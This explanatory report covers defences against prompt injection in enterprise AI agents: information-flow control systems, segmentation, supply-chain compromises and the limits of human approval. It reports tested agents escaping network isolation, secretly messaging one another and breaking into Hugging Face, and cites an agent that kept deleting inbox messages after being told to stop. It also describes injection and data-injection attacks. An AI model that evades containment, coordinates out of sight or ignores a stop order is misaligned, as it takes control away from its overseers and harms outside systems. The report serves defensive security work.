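CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the two-model and code-then-execute patterns. Its planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). To process an invoice, the program might fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount, look up the supplier's account number and create a draft.

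CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against the company's policies. For example, it can refuse to email private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An email can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch that the planning model didn't write.

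The planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so it can't handle Alice's to-do list, because the steps are in her email.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It gives every value an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the value. When the agent derives something from two values, the result is untrusted if either source was, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. This labelling, together with rules about where labelled data may go, is called information-flow control.

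The confidentiality label can prevent leaks even when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both emails has the permitted readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

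FIDES hides untrusted text from its planning model by default, but the model can choose to read it. Everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so it can no longer use many tools. The planning model can also query a quarantined model with a question that allows only a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no leaves very little room for an injected instruction, so a company may let the planning model act on it.

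### A changed bank account number

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the invoice assistant to prepare a payment for the latest invoice on an order worth £1,000. The email with the invoice asks for £400. It also says that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The manufacturer uses labels like those in FIDES:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
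| Request and order number | Clerk | Trusted | Accounts staff |
| Supplier's name | Purchase order | Trusted | Accounts staff, purchasing staff, this supplier |
| Account number on file | Supplier record | Trusted | Accounts staff, this supplier |
| Email text | Outside sender | Untrusted | Accounts staff, this supplier |
| £400 | Extracted from the email | Untrusted | Accounts staff, this supplier |
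| New account number | Extracted from the email | Untrusted | Accounts staff, this supplier |

Comments on the order would also be untrusted, because suppliers can write them, even though the rest of the order is trusted.

For the payment tool, the assistant may create a draft only if its decision to do so, the payee and the account number are all trusted. The amount may come from an untrusted source, but only if ordinary code confirms that it doesn't exceed what remains of the order's value. The payee must also be allowed to read anything the payment will show them.

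The request then goes through these steps:

1. The planning model reads the clerk's request, which is trusted.
2. The harness fetches the email and stores its text under the name EMAIL. The planning model sees the name but not the text.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the amount and the account number. If ⊔ means combining two labels and keeping the stricter one, each answer gets the label trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.
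4. The planning model requests a £400 draft to the supplier, using the new account number.
5. The harness checks the request. The decision and the payee are trusted, and the amount is within the order's value. The account number is untrusted, so the harness refuses to create the draft.

The system blocks the action because of where the account number came from. It doesn't judge whether the email is fraudulent, so it would also block a genuine change of bank. Someone in accounts would have to confirm the change with the supplier and update the supplier's record. The system would then treat the new number as trusted, and the same request would succeed.

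If the planning model had read the email itself, the harness would treat all its later decisions as untrusted and block even a draft that used the account number on file. Hiding the text from the planning model lets the assistant keep working after a stranger's email arrives.

The manufacturer does not need labels to stop this fraud. The earlier rule that the account number must match the supplier's record also stops the draft and is much easier to build. Labels are more useful when there is no record to compare a value with, as with the body of an email or a file the agent has summarised.

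### False data in a permitted field

Now suppose the email comes from the real supplier, which has delivered £400 of goods but invoices for £900. The account number matches the one on file, and the amount is within the order's value. Every label is correct, the harness creates the draft, and the manufacturer may overpay by £500.

The manufacturer could require the amount to come from a trusted source as well, but then the clerk would have to type it in. Information-flow control can establish that the amount came from the supplier, but not that it is correct. A better check would compare the invoice with the warehouse's record of what arrived, as accounts departments did before they had agents.

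Free text has the same weakness. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

An attacker can also try to make a model mistake untrusted text for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. Without extra defences, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of ordinary injected instructions. The agent still did the user's task, but it used data supplied by the attacker.

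A strict version of CaMeL, which also tracks influence through a program's branches, stopped all 108 attacks. Every other defence tested, including CaMeL with its normal policies, let through 22.2% to 50.0% of them. Such an attack should not change the refusal in the bank-account example, because everything the quarantined model extracts from the email stays untrusted, however the model interprets it. This protection requires a rule for that field, though. Choi and colleagues warn that writing good rules for many tools is difficult and that tracking data this finely often makes agents less useful.

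### How well do these designs work?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When they switched off the policy checks but still hid the text, 21 attacks succeeded. Hiding the text therefore provided most of the protection, but the guarantee depends on the policy checks.

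FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. FIDES did better with the reasoning model o1, because o1 was better at working with values it couldn't see.

CaMeL had a smaller drop in task completion. Narisetty and colleagues cite its published results on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

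Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. These designs seem to reduce completion rates less with better models, though the reduction is still large.

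CaMeL's benefit is harder to measure on strong models, because few test attacks succeed against them even without it. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with no CaMeL in place, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These figures don't show that a company can do without CaMeL, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that a score of zero on them doesn't mean a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

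In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose attacks do adapt. On GPT-4o-mini, they retested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which checks each call against a policy. One detector went from stopping every attack to missing 28.0%. Attacks worked best when the user's request left the choice of action to whatever the agent read, as in "deal with whatever Alice needs".

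Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in systems such as CaMeL and FIDES is premature because researchers have tested them mainly on fixed attacks. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark percentages, but it applies less to the security guarantees, because no wording in an email can make CaMeL's interpreter add a tool call. An adaptive attacker would do better to look for a mislabelled source or a field without a rule, and these benchmarks hardly test for either.

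### Can small models use them?

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that many small models can't write the programs that CaMeL needs. On one of them, 68% of runs ended without a working program.

Their own system, CapLite, uses ordinary code to derive security rules from the tools' descriptions instead of asking the model to write them. Before reading untrusted text, the model must commit to every action that changes something. CapLite asks the user to confirm any argument that determines whom or what such an action affects, such as a recipient, an account or an amount, unless it appears in the user's request.

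The table gives averages for 15 openly available models, 13 of them small, on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.66% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite also stopped two kinds of attack that Xu and colleagues designed to defeat it. It is cheap and apparently very secure, but it fails at seven tasks in ten, so it isn't much use. Some tasks failed because the test never answered CapLite's requests for confirmation, but these accounted for only 8% to 12% of failures on ordinary tasks. More often, the small model's plan left out an action that the task needed.

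CapLite would not suit the invoice assistant well. The clerk would have to type or confirm the account number and amount for every payment, which would save little work over filling in the draft themselves. CapLite also doesn't protect the text of messages.

### Asking for approval less often

Many agents already ask a person to approve every important action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that agents with information-flow control should be compared with these agents, rather than with agents that act without restriction. An agent with information-flow control needs to ask for approval only when it can't establish that an action follows the rules.

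PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can account for them when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted. If Alice's email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any line from an attacker that the user missed.

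With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every important action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person approving would stop any attack, so the results don't measure how often people approve a harmful action.

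FLOWSH extends the same approach to the command line, where agents run programs and change files. It's hard to tell in advance what a command will do, so FLOWSH tracks which files and websites each command reads as it runs. It holds back file changes until it has checked their labels. It checks network requests before sending them, because sent data can't be taken back.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) compared the FLOWSH system with a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On office work, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. None of the 19 attacks succeeded in a separate test, which assumed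 that an injection gave the attacker full control of the model's output.

PRUDENTIA and FLOWSH are probably the most useful of the 2026 designs for companies, because they reduce a cost that companies already pay.

### What the guarantees assume

All these systems trust the user's request. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into that request, the planning model treats the email as an instruction. The systems also trust the tools and their descriptions. They don't protect against mistakes the model makes in interpreting the task.

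The labels must also be correct. According to Microsoft, GitHub's connector labels everything from a private code repository as trusted. That is a reasonable default, but if an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private repository, the connector labels the customer's text as trusted.

The rules must also cover every route by which data can leave. Microsoft suggests treating links to websites that aren't on an approved list as public channels, so that private data can't be sent through them. That would block many leaks, but EchoLeak sent data through a Microsoft Teams address that was on such a list. A label-based rule that exempted the same address would have allowed the leak.

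An assistant can leak information without sending out any labelled value. Suppose it sends a supplier one message if its invoice is the largest that month and a different message if it isn't. Neither message contains a confidential figure, but the supplier can infer from the one it receives whether any other invoice was larger. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues say that preventing it would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies a similar gap in how CaMeL tracks the branches of a program.

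Dividing work among agents can break the guarantee, even when CaMeL protects each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents. The first got job applicants' details from the second, which read them from a database, then had them summarised and passed the summary to the third to send to a colleague. An attacker had planted a line in the database, and it was carried into the summary. The third agent treated everything it received from the first as its user's instructions, so it followed the planted line and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

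They fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data with its labels, and by making the interpreter block data from tools from entering the instructions. Attacks had succeeded 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded after the fix. The change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are even harder to protect, because the parts of a screenshot aren't labeled. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents, but the adapted system protects only probabilistically against false data on the screen. One visual attack got past its strongest checks, even at a setting that heavily favored security over usefulness.

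### Do enterprise products use these designs?

Microsoft has begun to release information-flow control, mainly as an experimental option for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, though developers have to switch it on. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool also has an experimental version, which enforces rules for only some tools. GitHub's MCP server can supply labels if a company turns them on in its settings, and Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to some of its workplace connectors.

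Neither of Microsoft's announcements lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products that enforce these labels. Researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak in that copilot.

Microsoft calls FIDES experimental for several practical reasons. Developers have to label each source of data, and any tool they forget to label counts as trusted and public. This default is risky, and Microsoft has asked whether it should be stricter. Once one untrusted item enters the planning model's context, everything the agent does afterwards normally counts as untrusted. Approval requests don't yet fully explain the labels. Microsoft advises against using FIDES for agents that have no privileged tools, or whose inputs all come from one trusted source.

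Connectors add more work because, to bring a new server under the gateway, a company must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels those results, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft hopes to agree with MCP's developers on a standard way to pass labels, which would spare companies some of this work.

The work is manageable for the invoice assistant, which uses four systems and does one job. A general workplace copilot may connect to hundreds of tools, and its users expect it to act on whatever their colleagues send them. A manufacturer that builds its own assistant can therefore adopt one of these designs now, but if it buys a copilot, it depends on the vendor to adopt one.

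## What limits the damage when an agent or a connected service is compromised?

Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES can keep a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the harness, the tools or the credentials. An attacker who takes over a connector, or steals the token it uses, does not need to trick the model. Companies limit the damage through segmentation, dividing systems so that compromising one part does not give access to the others.

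Segmentation removes connections between systems, but an agent needs some connections to do its work. An attacker who controls the agent can use those connections and reach other systems through them. If a support agent can reach a billing program that can reach the refund system, blocking the agent's direct connection to refunds may achieve little.

### Limits around a running agent

A company can run an agent in a container, which has its own files but shares the host machine's operating system, or in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and is generally harder to escape. Either should prevent code that the agent runs from reading other files on the host or interfering with other programs. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository that contains hidden instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test.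 Isolation keeps that software away from the rest of the developer's machine. But the agent's proposed fix still has to leave the container or virtual machine, and it may contain something harmful. OpenAI therefore wants the repository's rules to block unsafe changes, and the agent to be able to propose a change but not merge it.

Limits on outbound connections restrict where a compromised agent can send data. The invoice assistant only needs to reach the mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier records, the payment system and the model provider, so the manufacturer can block everything else. Data can still leave through those five connections, for example in a payment reference. Allowing a public file-sharing service would increase the risk, because the attacker may also have a folder there. The limit also has to work as documented, and ReLeak showed that the one on Copilot's code interpreter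 didn't.

A credential broker is a separate program that attaches a token to each call after the model requests it, which keeps tokens out of the model's context. An injection can still make the model request a call, and the broker will attach a valid token to any call it accepts. Brokers are therefore much better at preventing token theft than token misuse.

A tool gateway sits between the harness and the tools, and refuses calls to any tool that isn't in the company's registry. OpenAI recommends recording who owns each tool, which agents may use it and what effect it should have, so that an agent can't use a tool just because it has found it. Harmful calls still get through if the rules allow them. An agent with a command line and unrestricted network access may also be able to bypass the gateway, so the gateway needs outbound network limits that make it the only route to the tools.

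### When one agent can reach the next

In the customer-support scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company hasn't properly reviewed the privileges of a scheduling component from an outside supplier. When the component is compromised, old approvals let an attacker use account-management functions through it. Because the company has poorly separated its agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds, reads their data and manipulates payments.

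The company needs to check permissions afresh on every call and give each agent its own environment and credentials. The permission checks alone would block the attacker from the account-management functions, but might still leave a way into the billing agent. If the company only separated the agents, the attacker couldn't get beyond the support agent but could still misuse all of its permissions. The agencies also warn against sharing secret keys among agents, since an attacker who stole one key could impersonate all of them.

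Agents that work together can't be completely separate. A support agent presumably has to pass customers' refund requests to the refund agent, so a compromised support agent can send false requests through the same channel. The agencies point out that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first. The refund agent should therefore look up the order and the original payment itself. If it can refund only what a customer has paid, and only to the card used, false requests will cost the company money, but the attacker won't receive any of it unless they are also a customer.

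### Tools that change after approval

A tool's maker can change it after a company has reviewed and approved it. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that only reads data but gains a write action or a new destination in an update. OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

Each MCP server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and the harness normally passes these to the model. A malicious server can put instructions in a description, and the model may read them before it calls the tool. The six agencies also warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

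A gateway can store a fingerprint of each tool's approved description and parameters, and refuse calls to that tool if either changes. This catches a new action or a rewritten description, but not a change in what the tool does if its description and parameters stay the same.

A change of that kind happened in postmark-mcp, a free third-party MCP server that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the package had worked normally for 15 versions before the next one secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The server added a recipient to emails that users wanted their agents to send, so nobody had to manipulate a model.

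Limiting outbound traffic wouldn't have stopped the copied emails, because they left through Postmark, which a company using the tool would have had to allow. Pinning the package to a known version would have worked better, because the company would have kept the harmless version until somebody reviewed the new one. The package has since been removed from the public registry, but that didn't remove it from companies that had already installed it.

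A company can keep software at a fixed version only if it installs the software itself. A supplier that runs a connected service can change it at any time, and usually also holds the customer's token.

### The Drift theft

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens for these connections to copy data from many companies.

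Google's Threat Intelligence Group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". These accounts could both be true, because Salesforce has many customers and some of the potentially affected organisations may have lost nothing. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) goes further than Google and says that the attackers compromised more than 700 entities.

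Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases among the data the attacker queried. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Google concluded that the attacker's main aim was to collect such credentials.

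According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that the attacker first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and then into Drift's cloud environment, where the attacker obtained the customers' tokens. None of these steps involved the chatbot's model, and the tokens would have been just as useful if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why the tokens were there.

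| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker copies data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
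| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some integrations still disabled |

The attacks on Salesforce data stopped once the companies revoked the tokens on 20 August, according to Google. But Drift also had tokens for other services. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also compromised the tokens for Drift's email integration, and only then revoked them. Some customers had connected Drift to a service with an API key, a long-lived secret that works much like a password. They had to revoke the key at that service themselves.

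Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and network services company, published an unusually detailed account of its own losses. The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the connections.

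Support cases contain whatever customers type into them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. It also disconnected all outside integrations from Salesforce, reconnected them with new secrets, and began changing those secrets every week.

Salesloft had separated its main application from Drift much better than it had separated Drift's customers from one another. Mandiant found no evidence that the attacker had done more than limited reconnaissance in the main application. Cloudflare's own services were unaffected. The serious failure was inside Drift, where one stolen token gave access to the tokens of any connected organisation, according to a Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop.

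### Customers whose data stayed safe

Okta, which sells sign-in software, also used Drift. The attacker tried to get into Okta's Salesforce system with a stolen token and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits this mainly to a rule that limited which network addresses could connect to that system. Other companies could have set the same rule, because Drift had published the addresses it used and Salesforce let customers restrict connections by address.

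Such a rule stops a thief who uses the token from somewhere else. It would probably not have stopped the same requests sent from Drift's own servers, and this attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment. Binding the token to Drift's software with a secret key has a similar weakness if the attacker can use the key where it is stored.

Two other companies were less exposed because they had fewer connections. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) explains that Sophos, a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Its sister business Secureworks had removed Drift and all its integrations in April, four months before the thefts.

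### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for customers. The models looked online for the answers to the test and eventually tried to steal them from Hugging Face.

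OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated in its first account, on 21 July. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which did. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work independently.

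According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began in the system that processes uploaded datasets. The agents used one machine there to collect credentials and move into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together) over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models and datasets. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

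The table outlines which limits failed and what the two companies changed. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Limit | How it failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network limits | A permitted service had its own route to the internet | High-risk tests lose direct and indirect internet access, and independent firewalls enforce this |
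| Separation between OpenAI's agents | All of them could write to the same service | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services |
| Isolation of OpenAI's research systems | Agents gained administrator access to a cluster | High-risk code must run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network limits |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Its monitors of model reasoning weren't running on these tests | They must now cover all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
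| Hugging Face's data processing | Code in an uploaded dataset ran on a production machine and gave access to others | Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run |

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the staff who led the response to an outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service, which happened to erase the messages. The rebuild fixed known weaknesses but left the agents connected to a service with internet access. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

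OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this sort of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well they would detect something new.

The amount of effort OpenAI allowed was also part of the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join in. A cap on how long an agent may keep trying, which is normally meant to save money, would also have been a security control here.

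An invoice assistant is much less likely to behave like this. In OpenAI's later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the customer version of the harness and its standing instructions. But many companies use the same network layout, in which sensitive machines have no direct internet access but can use an internal service that fetches software from outside. OpenAI concludes in its report that blocking direct access is not enough when a machine can reach other systems that provide an indirect route.

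### Standing access, token lifetime and concentration

In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, Kutscher (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures" and does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The Drift theft fits that description well. The later Hugging Face incident fits less well because models found the flaws themselves, though they still used exposed credentials and permitted connections.

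Drift's tokens gave it standing access, meaning they worked whether or not anyone was chatting. A website chat agent had no obvious need to copy the text of every support case. Mandiant found other integrations with more access than they needed. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the example of one that only needed to read logs but could also end up with the right to delete stored data. The report recommends giving each integration its own identity and only the permissions it needs. Secureworks had gone further by deleting an integration altogether, which disrupts no one's work if nobody uses it.

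Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less than one might expect. The main theft from Cloudflare took under four minutes, so even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. Drift also had refresh tokens, which an attacker can use to keep getting new access tokens without anyone signing in again.

About four and a half days passed between the attacker's first login and the main theft. If Cloudflare had already been replacing Drift's secret weekly, on a schedule unrelated to the attack, the chance of a replacement in that period would have been about 65% (4.5/7). The attacker would then have needed the new secret, which might not have been hard to get with continuing access to Drift's token store. Short lifetimes work best against a thief who copied a token once and can't get back in.

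Concentration is a harder problem because a company can't solve it just by using more suppliers. Suppose the manufacturer connects 40 services from 40 suppliers, each with a 1% annual chance of a breach. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If ten suppliers provided four services each, with the same 1% risk per supplier, that chance would fall to about 10%, but each breach would expose four services. The average number of exposed services is 0.4 a year in both cases. Using fewer suppliers therefore makes sense only if they are better protected or the company could survive the larger loss.

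However, a supplier with hundreds of customers is worth far more effort to an attacker than any one of them. Two months after the Drift theft, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. Okta says the attackers could reach the tokens of more than 200 organisations. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and reports that the same controls protected it again.

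While investigating the intrusion, Hugging Face also found that it couldn't rely on leading commercial models to analyse the attack records. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, so the credentials in those records stayed in-house. It now advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

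## Does human approval work as a boundary?

Systems usually require a person's approval when software can't determine whether an agent's action is safe. Progent requires it before loosening a policy, and the manufacturer's policy requires it when a payment falls outside the order. Either check protects the company only if the person receives an accurate request and reads it.

### What an approval has to do

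Human approval works as a boundary only if the harness or the affected system holds the call until a person answers. Telling the model to ask first is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", an instruction that was only text in the prompt. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop.

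The person also has to know what they are approving. OpenAI says that reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An accounts employee approving a payment should see the payee, the amount, the account number and whether that number matches the supplier's record. The harness should take these details from the pending call, because a model that has followed a malicious email could describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

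*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

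An approval must also apply to one exact action. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a £400 payment and then change the account number. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a design that builds the approval request from the pending action and shows it in a part of the browser the agent can't alter. Just before the action runs, the software checks the recipient and amount against what the person approved. The approval should also expire, so an agent can't reuse it in a later session.

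Even an exact description of the pending action may not be enough if the danger comes from combining it with earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing what the action would complete, given what the agent has already done. For example, "Send this summary to a customer" is much easier to judge if the approval prompt adds that the summary draws on a confidential file.

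### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many approve without reading, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach. A high approval rate isn't evidence of trust either. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

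A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

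The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated alternative. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss most of them.

People did better in Yan's experiment, though still not well. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Fewer prompts didn't make participants noticeably stricter. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, while those who decided on only ten actions, chosen by a model and including all seven, blocked 53.9%.

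A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was at work. Users in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Some of these actions were mild, and participants may have wanted them. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

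Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said the same.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Training developers on past incidents therefore probably won't fix careless approval.

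### Effects the approver never saw

Someone who reads every word of a request can still approve more than they realise. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, studied approved commands that start further work. In one case, the approval record correctly listed a command to install software packages. The installation then ran another script that changed a file, but the record contained nothing about file changes.

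Researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They sorted the effects into six broad classes, including file changes and network access, and checked whether each record left out any class that occurred.

| Information used | Records missing an effect, out of 111 |
|---|---|
| What the approval record stated | 40 |
| The above, plus what such commands normally do | 17 |
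| The above, plus the project's configuration files and scripts | 13 |

All the information in the table was available before any approval. The last 13 gaps came from the researchers' own test cases. In 11 runs on real public projects, the number of incomplete records fell from ten to two, then to none.

Zhang and colleagues propose an *effect-bound record*. Before asking for approval, a program reads the configuration files and scripts, predicts the effects and attaches them to the request. In a test on 17 new workflows, this cut the number of missing effects from ten to three. But the policy they tested required an extra approval in 17 of 18 cases, which would quickly tire the person answering. A stricter rule reduced this to seven of 18, but it failed to flag two of the seven cases where the command alone hadn't revealed every effect.

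The study shows that approval records are often incomplete, but it does not show that attackers have exploited the gaps. Only eight of the 40 incomplete records came with evidence that someone had permitted the action, and none met the study's full test for linking the approval to the exact conditions in which the command ran. The same hidden effects occur when a person types the command.

The same problem can occur outside programming. Suppose the manufacturer's payment system automatically emails each payee a notice that includes the payment reference. An employee who approves a payment after checking only the amount and the account number would also be approving an email they haven't seen.

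### Two hundred requests a day

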